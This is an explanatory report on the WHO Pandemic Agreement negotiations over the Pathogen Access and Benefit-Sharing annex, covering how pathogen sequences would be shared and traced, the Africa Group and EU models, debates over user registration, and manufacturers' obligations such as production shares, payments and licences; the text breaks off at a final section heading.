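# Fair access to pathogen sequence data in the WHO Pandemic Agreement negotiations

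## Why countries are negotiating over pathogen sequences

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is an international treaty on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks that began during the COVID-19 pandemic. Countries cannot sign it until they adopt an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), which is still unfinished. The annex would set the rules for a WHO system in which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and those who use them share the resulting benefits, such as vaccines, treatments, tests and money.

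Such a bargain is fairly easy to enforce for a vial of virus, because a laboratory can withhold it until the recipient signs. Much of the difficulty in the talks arises because anyone can copy sequence data once it is online and, for many purposes, use the copy instead of the vial.

### What a sequence is and what it does

A virus or bacterium carries its genetic instructions in DNA or RNA, long molecules built from four chemical units that biologists write as letters. Sequencing a pathogen means reading those letters in order. The result is a text file. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, the file is about 30,000 letters long. Negotiators call this data "sequence information" and the physical samples "materials".

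A pathogen's genome sequence has three main uses. PCR, the standard laboratory test for a virus, detects short stretches of its genome, so anyone with the sequence can choose which stretches to target and order the reagents. Vaccine designers use the sequence to find the gene for a surface protein that the immune system can learn to recognise; an mRNA vaccine delivers a version of that gene's instructions to human cells. Because viruses pick up copying errors as they spread, epidemiologists can compare sequences from many patients to see which cases are linked and when a new variant starts to displace the others.

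In early 2020, sequence data allowed laboratories to design a test and a vaccine for SARS-CoV-2 without a sample of the virus. Scientists in China and Australia posted the first genome on 11 January. A Berlin laboratory designed a PCR test using the related SARS virus of 2003 as a stand-in, and WHO published the protocol within days. The American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design on 13 January and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March.

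Laboratories still need physical samples of a virus to check how well a test performs, to measure whether the antibodies a vaccine produces block a new variant, and to try out drugs. The laboratory networks of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is also WHO's office for the Americas, use both samples and sequence data to characterise pathogens and to help develop tests, vaccines and medicines.

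### Indonesia and the influenza framework

The grievance behind the talks predates COVID-19. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO surveillance network free of charge. The network passed useful strains to vaccine makers, which sold the vaccine to whoever could pay.

Indonesia broke with this custom in late 2006. By then, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than 50 people there, more than in any other country. The government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission, and it had no assurance that it could afford the vaccine. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples and claimed sovereignty over the virus as a national biological resource. The refusal hurt other countries because outside scientists could no longer properly track how H5N1 was changing in Indonesia, but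 it also gave the government leverage.

Four years of formal negotiation followed, and in May 2011 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under the framework, countries send influenza viruses with pandemic potential to the WHO network. A company outside the network that wants these viruses signs a contract with WHO and chooses its contributions from a list that includes donated vaccine, vaccine at affordable prices and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year into a common fund.

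The signed contracts are looser than the model text. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, a briefing from the Geneva Graduate Institute. Under the model text, vaccine makers donate at least 10% of their pandemic production and reserve at least another 10% at affordable prices, though these terms are negotiable. Many makers agreed to donate 8% and reserve 2%. Other firms pledged fixed quantities, such as 250,000 diagnostic kits or 25 million syringes, and some research institutions agreed only to "consider contributing". The briefing also cites work by the legal scholar Michelle Rourke on force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations when events overwhelm it. Some contracts define these events to include pandemic influenza, which is what the pledges are for. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows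 how well the contracts would work in one.

A second weakness led directly to the present dispute. The PIP contracts apply to physical virus, and the framework's definition of the materials that trigger them does not include sequence data. When H7N9 bird flu appeared in China in 2013, Chinese scientists put its sequences online, and researchers working with the drug company Novartis used them to build a candidate vaccine virus before samples arrived from China. Pathogens other than influenza had no comparable framework.

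### COVID-19: fast sharing, slow vaccines

Scientists went on to share millions of SARS-CoV-2 sequences, but vaccines reached countries much less evenly. On 18 January 2021, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 higher-income countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given only 25 doses. At the end of that year, roughly three in four people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

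On 25 November 2021, scientists in South Africa announced a heavily mutated variant, soon named Omicron, that they and colleagues in Botswana had found by sequencing. Britain announced a halt to flights from six southern African countries the same day, and the European Union and the United States imposed restrictions within days. Dutch authorities later found the variant in samples taken before the announcement, so the bans came too late to keep it out of Europe. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science.

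The PABS Annex bears on some of these grievances more than others. Binding commitments from manufacturers would directly address part of the vaccine gap, which arose partly because rich governments had bought up early supply in advance. But a company's contract with WHO could not have prevented India from holding back vaccine exports in 2021, when its own epidemic surged. The Agreement's article on pathogen sharing has no rule about travel bans, and under Article 22 the WHO secretariat has no power to order states to admit or turn away travellers. A country that reports a new variant under the PABS system could therefore still have its flights cancelled the next day.

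Countries agree that the outcome of COVID-19 was unfair. In the Agreement's preamble (WHO, 2025), the parties are "deeply concerned by the inequities" that hindered access to health products. But they disagree about what to do. *WHA79*, a report by Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) for the advocacy group Third World Network, quotes Burkina Faso's delegate at the 2026 Assembly on "the limits of a system based on voluntary commitments".

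### What Article 12 settles

Article 12 of the Agreement establishes the PABS system and sets its outline, but leaves most of the working rules to the Annex. The division below follows the text reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025). A "pandemic emergency" is the highest level of WHO alert, and a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is the level below it.

| Matter | Fixed in Article 12 | Left to the Annex |
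|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pathogens with pandemic potential, both as materials and as sequence information | The definitions of these terms |
| Data | The system must address both traceability and open access to data | How to reconcile the two |
| Pandemic emergency | Participating manufacturers give WHO access to a share of production, with a target of 20% | Who counts as a participating manufacturer |
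| PHEIC | Some benefit-sharing, under binding contracts with WHO | Which products, and how much of them |
| Money | Benefits include annual monetary contributions | Who pays, and how much |
| Other benefits | Contracts include options such as licences, training and joint research | Which options a user must accept |
| Start | All elements begin to operate at the same time | The terms on which they begin |

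Some of these gaps are large. Filling the one in the data row would require a system that lets countries trace who uses a sequence while keeping it open, and states disagree about whether users should have to register first.

Article 12 twice uses the often-quoted phrase "on an equal footing" for the rapid sharing of materials and sequence information and the "rapid, timely, fair and equitable" sharing of benefits. Neither ranks above the other. Because both must also start at the same time, this has one definite consequence: countries cannot begin sharing samples while the benefits wait for a later decision.

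How much more it demands is debatable. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026) takes the strict view that the Annex cannot bind states to share while leaving users free to opt in or stay out. The South Centre is an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Its reading is natural, but Article 12 does not spell it out. The article is firmest about a pandemic emergency, for which it gives a percentage. For a PHEIC, and for most benefits outside emergencies, it refers to "options".

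Agreeing to share a pathogen gives a country less bargaining power if manufacturers can obtain the pathogen as sequence information anyway. At the November 2026 talks, Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, responded to the view that they can: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

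### Why signature has to wait

Article 31 opens the Agreement for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the Annex, an arrangement that Morich and colleagues call uncommon in international law. States could not settle the PABS rules by May 2025, so they set them aside for the Annex to save the rest of the Agreement. This order also lets each government see the terms for both pathogen access and benefit-sharing before it commits to either. But the whole treaty has to wait, including parts with little connection to sequences, such as a planned global supply network for health products. The adopting resolution only urges states to follow the Agreement voluntarily if a pandemic comes first.

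Ratification follows signature, and the Agreement enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth state or regional organisation has formally joined. In May 2026 Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, said this was "two to three years away", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

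### The talks so far

The Assembly set up the first negotiating body in December 2021 and gave it until May 2024, but it finished a year late. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that 124 countries voted for the Agreement in committee the day before its final adoption, with none against and 11 abstaining.

A new body, the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG), began work on the Annex in July 2025 with a deadline of May 2026. Its steering bureau produced a first draft that October. Morich and colleagues write that delegations spent the next two meetings putting back wording they wanted, and the draft grew from seven pages to thirty-seven. By 1 May 2026 the negotiators had conceded that they needed more time. On 19 May the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026), though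 some accounts date the decision to 22 May. The Assembly also allowed for a special session in 2026 in case agreement came early.

The negotiating group's ninth meeting, IGWG9, ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and ended without a deal. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the group, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. Further rounds are planned for January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms May 2027 as the target. WHO is also choosing Tedros's successor during this period, and Patnaik's *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO* (2026) discusses the negotiations in the context of that election.

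### Who is negotiating

Two overlapping blocs lead the developing countries' side. The Africa Group consists of African member states. At IGWG9, Algeria spoke for the group and also for Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, which WHO counts in its Eastern Mediterranean region. The Group for Equity has members from different regions. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, counts 33 member states, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, which also belongs to the Africa Group.

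The European Union negotiates for its 27 members and is the most prominent negotiator on the high-income side, which also includes Norway and Canada. Several of these countries have large pharmaceutical companies. In July 2026 the Africa Group and the EU each proposed a model of the whole system, and negotiators now focus largely on the differences between the two.

The United States left WHO in January 2026 and is not taking part in the negotiations. It still affects the outcome because it has been signing its own agreements with developing countries, offering aid and commercial deals in exchange for pathogen samples and outbreak data. Morich and colleagues had counted 15 such agreements by that month.

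Companies and charities have no vote, and the IGWG has mostly kept them out of the negotiating room. An international federation, IFPMA, represents the research-based drug industry. Its *79th World Health Assembly (WHA79)* (2026) presents the sector as a "critical partner" and points to supplies that companies have offered to set aside. Civil society groups include Third World Network and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). In *Open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), MSF regretted the missed deadline and called on governments to finish a system with enforceable benefit-sharing.

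## How sequences would be shared and traced

Suppose a hospital laboratory in Country A sequences a previously undescribed virus from a patient with unexplained pneumonia. The IGWG Bureau's *Draft Annex* (2026), dated 9 March, sets out what the government and later users of the sequence would have to do. Negotiators have since reworded some of these steps and are still arguing about others.

### From detection to upload

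Country A's duties apply only if the virus is a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The March draft defines this as a pathogen that could both keep spreading among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. Nobody can be sure in the first week of an outbreak whether the virus meets either condition.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that at IGWG8, the September 2026 round, states moved towards using a list of known pathogens and a set of criteria for new ones. They had not yet negotiated how to draw up the list or the criteria. Many developing countries want the definition to be "comprised of" these two groups, so that they know exactly what they must share. Most developed countries prefer "including", which leaves room for other pathogens. The wording on variants and mutations of known pathogens is still in brackets, meaning it has not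 been agreed, so it is unclear whether a future variant like Omicron would count.

Ebola is a hard case because it has caused several international emergencies but never a pandemic, and it spreads mainly through direct contact with body fluids. Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens of this kind without committing to share products during a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A delegate from a developing country answered that a duty to share such pathogens must also bring benefits during PHEICs and smaller outbreaks. Other delegations, rich and poor, would start with a narrow list of pathogens.

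Under the March draft, Country A first carries out a national risk assessment. It must then share samples with a laboratory in a WHO-coordinated network and upload the sequence to a recognized database, in both cases "as soon as available, on a priority basis". The draft sets no deadline in hours or days. The country must notify WHO only when it shares samples, so if it had uploaded a sequence but not yet sent a sample, it would have no separate duty to tell WHO.

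By September, states broadly agreed on the order of steps: assess the risk, notify WHO, make the samples and sequences available, and attach identifiers to both. They had not agreed to make any of these steps legally binding. Developed countries proposed that states notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen. The European Union worried that a government might find a dangerous pathogen and not report it because it posed no active risk. Other countries replied that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote reservoirs, where the viruses do not immediately threaten people.

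The November text from IGWG9 listed 48 hours as one option for timing, alongside "as soon as possible" and "in a timely manner". China asked developed countries whether they, in turn, would share vaccines, treatments and tests within 48 hours of a new product reaching the market, according to Third World Network's *Would the Global South get medicines within 48 hours of market entry?* (2026). The starting point may matter more than the number of hours, because in the November text notice comes after the initial risk assessment. Unless that assessment has its own time limit, a 48-hour rule could still allow weeks to pass before notice is given.

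Country A would choose the database and would have to ensure that the sequence carries a unique persistent identifier, a permanent label linking it to its sample and to the country and laboratory of origin. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a summary by the diplomats who led the informal talks before the July round, records wide support for identifiers, which the originating laboratory would assign. Delegations had not settled what other information must accompany the identifier, or how to keep it attached when users pass the sequence on.

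### Download and use

The March draft would place fairly light requirements on databases. To gain WHO recognition, a database would have to provide sequences free of charge, publish its terms of use, preserve the record of where each sequence came from, keep the identifier attached and give WHO its records on request. It would also have to notify users that using a sequence commits them to sign a PABS contract or, if their purpose is not commercial, to accept other terms. It would not have to register users, so a notice on a web page might be enough.

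Users could work with the sequence only for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. They would have to credit the originating laboratory and could not claim intellectual property over the sequence "in the form received". That wording seems to leave room for a patent on a vaccine that uses an altered version. A university group that decided to commercialise its work would have to inform WHO.

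Enforcement is weak at this point. Databases must warn users that they may lose access if they breach the terms, "where applicable". It is hard to see how this could apply to a database with anonymous users, which has no accounts to suspend. WHO could withdraw recognition from a database that broke its own terms, but this would not affect a company that already had the file.

By July, delegations were open to click-wrap agreements, which users accept with a click before they see the data. They disagreed on whether the click should commit the user to share benefits or only to basic terms of use. The co-facilitators' summary describes user registration as "contentious". Third World Network reports that IGWG9 did not address sequence information and databases at all during its two weeks.

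### How laboratories share sequences now

Laboratories already choose between databases that work on very different principles. GenBank, run by the US National Institutes of Health, exchanges records daily with the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. Anyone can download records from all three anonymously, and their long-standing policy is not to restrict how records are used.

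Even the March draft's modest duty to notify users of obligations fits poorly with that policy. GenBank may also never sign an agreement with WHO, because it belongs to a government that has left the organisation. Yet the draft lets a recognized database follow its own policies on onward sharing. If Country A uploaded its sequence to the European archive, a copy would presumably appear in GenBank soon afterwards, even if GenBank had not accepted any PABS terms.

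GISAID started in 2008 as an influenza database, after scientists and governments complained that others were using their data in publications without credit. Users register under their own names and agree to acknowledge the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share sequences with unregistered people.

Many laboratories seem comfortable with such terms. By 2023, GISAID held more than 15 million SARS-CoV-2 sequences, more than the open archives did. Laboratories may also have chosen GISAID because it had established ties with influenza laboratories and checked submissions quickly. Registration did not prevent fast release, since scientists posted the first Omicron genomes on GISAID before South Africa publicly announced the variant.

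A researcher who builds a family tree of a virus from GISAID data can publish the tree but not the sequences behind it, so anyone who wants to repeat the work needs a GISAID account too. In early 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging colleagues to post coronavirus genomes in open archives.

Scientists have also complained about how GISAID decides who keeps access. In March 2023 it temporarily suspended researchers who had analysed Chinese sequences from the Wuhan market linked to many early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken its terms, which the researchers disputed. When users have to identify themselves, a database's operators can shut out those they are unhappy with, so registration under the PABS system would need clear grounds for suspension and a way to appeal.

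Newer databases mix the two approaches. In an interview quoted in *What Are The Two Models for Sharing Pathogens?* (Cullinan, 2026), Alexandra Finch, who manages a project for the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, explained that Pathoplexus lets scientists choose between open release and a limited period of restricted use. Finch said in July 2026 that recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks showed scientists using "a range of platforms", and gave GenBank, GISAID and Pathoplexus as examples of available platforms.

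Patnaik (2026) reported on the talks in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* on 18 September, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still in an Ebola emergency. Finch's remark is evidence that laboratories in an outbreak may not all use one database. It does not include the dates on which laboratories released Congolese genomes or the database that received them, so it cannot show whether registration delayed anyone.

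### The Federated and Hybrid Models

South Africa presented the Africa Group's model at the July round, and Spain presented the EU's. According to Buder's comparison, both models include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognized databases, identifiers and binding terms for users. The table shows how the Africa Group's document, *The Federated Model* (2026), and the EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), treat sequences.

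| Question | Federated Model | Hybrid Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | A national or regional "node", or a recognized international host, as the providing country chooses. WHO runs only an index. | One or more recognized databases, which may include existing ones |
| Who may download it? | Nobody. Users send their analysis to the node and receive the results. | Users who meet the conditions that the providing country has chosen |
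| Must users register? | Yes, once for the whole system | Only where the providing country requires it |
| What must users accept? | A data access agreement. Manufacturers also sign a PABS contract. | Click-wrap terms. The country may also require a signed PABS contract, a promise to sign one, or neither. |
| May countries share outside the system? | No. Sequences enter only recognized hosts. | Yes |
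| What changes in an emergency? | WHO's hub approves and routes requests faster, but downloads remain barred. | Participating manufacturers owe more. |

The Africa Group's design responds to a real imbalance. An African delegate told Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, that the present research system is biased against countries without their own laboratories and computing capacity. If analysis had to run where the data is, more of that capacity might end up in Africa. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan write that the providing country could permit downloads, but the Africa Group's document rules them out even in an emergency.

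The document says a query would take about 5 to 30 minutes and cites the European Genomic Data Infrastructure, which works across 22 countries. That network was built mainly for human genomes, which have to stay where they are for privacy reasons. It shows that remote analysis can work, but the same approach may not suit epidemiologists who need to compare thousands of viral genomes from dozens of countries every day, especially if some nodes have unreliable power or connections.

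A ban on downloads may also be impossible to maintain for genomes as small as those of viruses. Under the Federated Model, users could receive alignments and variant calls. An alignment sets sequences side by side, so it normally contains them. Variant calls list where a genome differs from a known reference, and anyone with the reference can use the list to rebuild most or all of the genome. If the nodes withheld these results, epidemiologists would lose basic tools. Vaccine designers need the actual sequence of the gene for the surface protein.

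The Hybrid Model's slides use traffic-light colors for the providing country's options: green for access with no benefit-sharing conditions, orange for access after a promise to sign a PABS contract, and red for access only after signing. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan point out that the orange option sets no deadline for signing and states no consequence for users who never sign. The red option could hardly work in a database with anonymous users, because its operators could not tell who had signed.

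Countries would also undercut each other. If Country A chose red and a neighbour with the same virus chose green, a company would go to the neighbour. In November 2025, Zimbabwe, speaking for 50 African states, had instead said that samples and sequences should "flow exclusively" through the WHO system, according to Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*. The EU replies that sharing is already fragmented and that a stricter system might not attract the companies whose contracts would produce the benefits.

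### Should users have to register?

Supporters of registration argue that WHO cannot enforce a user's promises without knowing who the user is. In *Open access or open extraction*, a promoted article in The Brussels Times, Brazilian and Namibian scientists argue that anonymous access lets a drug company download a sequence with no record of the transaction. An identifier shows where a sequence came from but not who downloaded it, and Buder notes that an identifier creates no legal obligation by itself.

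The EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland are among the opponents of user registration, which they have argued raises technical problems. Negotiators discussed this with database operators on 7 and 8 July. *User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS says developing countries* (Ramakrishnan and Shashikant, 2026) describes the discussions, relying on unnamed delegates, who said they had heard nothing that made registration impractical. It reports that GISAID offered to develop a "PABS Access Token" and that Pathoplexus was willing to support a system with or without registration, provided that the system fitted its values. The account comes from Third World Network, which campaigns for registration, but its claim that a database can register users is believable because GISAID has done so for years.

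GenBank and its partners objected to policing their users. Instead, all the databases except GISAID suggested using AI to search patents, regulatory documents and publications for sequence identifiers. By the end of the sessions they conceded that this would be difficult, since a company has little reason to cite an identifier if doing so could cost it money.

The better objection to registration is that it would limit what databases can share with each other. Registration would be pointless if a database that requires it passed sequences to one that does not. GenBank and its two partners would therefore have to exclude PABS sequences from their daily exchange, unless all three changed their rules. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant reply that databases can work together without copying each other's data. That is true for many searches, but a hospital that compared an unknown virus with GenBank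 alone could then miss the match from Country A.

Both sides also appeal to openness, which Article 12 requires along with traceability. GenBank's defenders use "open" to mean that anyone can take, combine and republish the data. Supporters of registration point out that Germany, at WHO, has repeatedly described GISAID as open access. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, sides with the scientists who want fewer conditions. Love warns that tying equity to information would impede the collaboration that new products depend on.

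### A vaccine from an untraced sequence

Suppose a company that has never signed a PABS contract makes a successful vaccine against Country A's virus. It downloaded the sequence anonymously from a recognized database whose web page displayed the notice of terms.

WHO would first have to show that the company used this sequence. The vaccine itself might be weak evidence. Designers of the main mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 made two changes to the virus's spike protein and rewrote much of the genetic sequence encoding it so that human cells would produce it efficiently, and the result matched no natural genome. Even if the company admitted where it got the sequence, its lawyers could argue that a notice it never accepted was not a contract.

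Registration would improve WHO's position considerably by giving it a name, a date and a record that the company had accepted the terms. A company could still get around this if a university scientist registered and passed it the file, or if an employee signed up as a non-commercial researcher. The July summary records concern about the second route. But in both cases an identifiable person would have breached the terms, and a large firm might not want to take that risk.

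Now suppose a traveller carries the virus to Country B, which has not joined the Agreement. A laboratory there sequences it and posts the genome in GenBank, and the company uses that copy. Genomes from the start of an outbreak can be nearly or completely identical, as many SARS-CoV-2 genomes were in January 2020, so no test of the vaccine could show which copy the company had used. Registration in the PABS system would not help, because the company never entered the system. The Federated Model would not help either, because its rule that benefits are due whichever country supplied the sequence covers only sequences within the system.

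Some obligations can therefore be enforced without knowing who used a sequence, and registration is less powerful than its supporters suggest. Under the March draft, a manufacturer that has signed a PABS contract must offer WHO a share of its production in a pandemic emergency, regardless of whose sequence it used. For such a company, download records would matter mainly for calculating its annual payment, which takes account of use. Registration is most useful for binding companies that have not signed and cannot easily get the sequence elsewhere. Few companies may be in that position once a virus has spread to a few countries, which is one reason Love would attach the obligation to product sales instead.

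There is still a reasonable case for GISAID-style registration with downloads allowed. It would give WHO evidence against some users and take only a modest amount of time, though it would do more harm to the links between databases. The case for a total ban on downloads is much weaker, because a ban would burden every public health laboratory and still not stop the company that used Country B's copy. The co-facilitators have asked whether some types of user could register under lighter rules. Database operators would then have to decide who counts as a commercial user, which would require asking people who they are.

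## What users would owe in return

A user's obligations would depend mainly on what kind of organisation it is. The IGWG Bureau's March draft has three classes of user. Participating manufacturers make vaccines, treatments or tests and have signed a PABS contract. Other commercial users include small companies that design vaccines but do not produce them. Non-commercial users are mostly universities and public laboratories.

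| | Participating manufacturer | Other commercial user | Non-commercial user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic emergency | Gives WHO access to a target of 20% of production, with at least 10% donated | No share of production | No share of production |
| PHEIC | Accepts "options" for supplying WHO, with no percentage | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Money | Pays annually, at a rate still to be set | Pays annually, at a rate still to be set | Considers paying |
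| Other benefits | Chooses at least two from a list of five, including training, joint research and licences | Chooses at least one from a similar list | Considers training, joint research or outbreak forecasting |
| Credit | Acknowledges the providers | Acknowledges the providers | Acknowledges the providers, involves their scientists and seeks to make them co-authors |

A company that licenses others to make its vaccine still counts as a manufacturer, so it could not avoid the 20% obligation by outsourcing production. It might avoid the obligation by selling the design outright to a company that had not signed.

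Negotiators have not agreed on any of this. According to the South Centre, many delegations felt that the draft left out their proposals, and negotiators in the March round used it only as an additional input to an older text.

### What 20% of production would mean

Suppose a company has signed a contract and makes 100 million doses of vaccine a month during a pandemic emergency. WHO would have access to 20 million of them. The company would donate at least 10 million of those and reserve the rest for WHO to buy at affordable prices.

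The percentage applies to "real-time production", so WHO would get its doses as they left the factory. It would not have to wait, as poorer countries did in 2021, until the company had filled earlier orders from rich governments.

Only the donated part has a fixed minimum. For the rest, the draft allows "flexibility based on the nature and capacity" of each manufacturer. Many influenza vaccine makers used similar flexibility in the PIP Framework to reserve 2% instead of 10%. If this company also reserved 2%, WHO would get 12 million doses a month.

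A share of production also provides no doses until production starts. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists posted the genome. If the company made 5 million doses in its first month, WHO's share would be 1 million.

The number of companies that sign matters just as much. If ten companies of this size supplied the world and three had contracts, WHO would have access to 60 million doses out of a billion, or 6%.

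If a company's host country held back vaccine exports, as India did in 2021, the company could not ship the doses meant for WHO and might argue that it was excused from delivering them. The March draft does not require the host government to allow their export.

The draft does not define "affordable". In 2020 the United States agreed to pay $19.50 a dose for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, while the Serum Institute of India offered AstraZeneca's to poorer countries for at most $3. At those prices, the 10 million reserved doses would cost $195 million or $30 million a month. The draft does not specify where WHO would get the money.

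### Emergencies below the pandemic level

WHO declared eight public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) between 2009 and 2024, and only two, the 2009 influenza and COVID-19, became pandemics. The PHEIC rules would therefore probably apply more often than the 20% rule for pandemics, but they are much weaker. Contracts would have to include "options" on access to products, "such as" supplying WHO on request, at affordable prices, when products are available.

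The draft has a clause that covers both PHEICs and WHO requests for products, but it lists supply on request only as an example, so a manufacturer could perhaps offer something else. The South Centre's complaint that the draft contains no PHEIC-specific obligation and no mechanism for WHO to request products is therefore fair in substance, though not quite right.

In December 2025 the Africa Group and the Group for Equity proposed that manufacturers reserve 20% of production during a PHEIC too, at not-for-profit prices. The South Centre argues that this stage matters most because rich governments have often not yet bought up the supply. A vaccine for a new virus may not exist by then. The proposal would help sooner with diseases such as mpox and Ebola, for which some products already exist, though 20% of a small output may not be enough.

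Drug companies want the system to have a narrower scope. IFPMA says in *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) that the scope "should focus on pandemic emergencies". That would exclude most of the outbreaks in which African countries have needed vaccines and treatments.

### Annual payments

The March draft says that annual payments should follow "objective, transparent and measurable criteria" and take account of a company's nature, capacity and use of the system. It gives no rate. The two blocs' joint proposals ask commercial users for up to 1.5% of gross revenue from each product or service that relies on shared samples or sequences.

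A 1.5% charge on sales could raise a great deal of money. Pfizer reported about $37 billion in revenue from its COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and 1.5% of that is roughly $550 million, about twenty times what the PIP fund collects in a year. But the charge would bring in little between pandemics, when laboratories most need steady funding. The PIP fund avoids this problem by collecting a fixed total each year.

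The Cali Fund, set up under the UN biodiversity convention, is another attempt to charge for the use of genetic sequences. In November 2024, countries agreed that larger companies in sectors that benefit from sequence data, including pharmaceuticals, should pay an indicative rate of 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company is large enough if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Payment doesn't depend on whether a company used a particular sequence, so nobody has to trace the use of individual sequences.

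A company whose only product earns $1 billion would contribute $1 million at 0.1% of revenue, compared with as much as $15 million under the joint proposals. But the decision does not by itself oblige companies to pay. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025, and its first contribution was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI. Influenza vaccine makers pay far more into the PIP fund, which is tied to a virus-sharing network they need. This comparison favours the developing countries' view that payments should be a contractual duty, although the Cali Fund is new and covers much more than pathogens.

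### Licences and co-authorship

A licence lets another manufacturer make a product without infringing the owner's patents. Under the March draft, a participating manufacturer could choose training and joint research from the list of five benefits and never license anything. The joint proposals would make licences compulsory and also cover regulatory files, cell lines and manufacturing know-how.

Know-how matters because a patent explains only part of how to make a vaccine. Moderna said in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. But a WHO-backed centre in South Africa still had to work out how to make a similar vaccine from the published sequence, without the company's help.

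The joint proposals go further and would prohibit intellectual property claims on anything developed from shared samples or sequences. A company then couldn't patent a vaccine it designed from a sequence in the system, which would probably deter many investors. The South Centre describes a compromise in which the company gives WHO a free license and WHO passes the rights on to manufacturers in developing countries. That seems more workable, but IFPMA opposes "any language that limits intellectual property".

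Co-authorship is a much lighter obligation for users. Non-commercial users would have to involve scientists from the originating laboratory, especially those from developing countries, and "seek to ensure" that they become co-authors. This is reasonable for a study of twenty genomes from one hospital, but a study that compares 100,000 genomes from hundreds of laboratories could hardly do more than acknowledge the laboratories.

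### When the obligations should begin

More than 80 states, mainly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. One would govern samples that move between laboratories in the WHO network, and another would govern samples that leave it. A data access agreement would cover sequences. Users would have to accept the relevant terms before receiving a sample or sequence, and those who broke them could lose access or face arbitration.

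At the opening of the September 2026 round, several blocs argued for binding contracts. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, said that benefits should not depend on "ad hoc negotiations at a moment when certainty and solidarity are most needed" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied on behalf of the Group for Equity that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

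The EU's Hybrid Model includes binding PABS contracts, although Cullinan writes that the EU opposes such contracts. The dispute is over who must sign, how early, and how much of the text is standard. Buder reports that the EU and other industrialised countries object to full contractual duties from the earliest stages of research, whatever the user's purpose. They argue that these duties would slow research, burden small companies most and drive users out of the system.

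The objection is weak on financial grounds, because a start-up with no sales would owe nothing under a 1.5% charge on sales. But it would still have to accept terms on patents and licences before it knew whether it had a product, and it might need a lawyer to explain them. Negotiators could meet much of this concern by requiring only a short set of terms at download, and a full contract when a company starts clinical trials or applies for approval.

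In May 2026 the Assembly told the negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder notes that this leaves less room for a voluntary system. The instruction leaves open whether the Annex will contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would build on with each company.

A treaty binds only states, and a contract binds manufacturers only if they sign it. South Centre's *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) objected that governments would have "no obligation to require manufacturers to sign". The March draft did not add such an obligation.

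The South Centre also wants a minimum number of manufacturers to sign before states have to share anything, a condition that an earlier text contained in brackets. The March draft repeats the rule that all parts of the system start together, although the South Centre says the draft omits it. The draft has no test of whether enough companies have joined for the benefits to be real. A minimum number would provide that test, but it would also let a few large companies stop the whole system from starting by refusing to sign.

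### What the drug industry would accept

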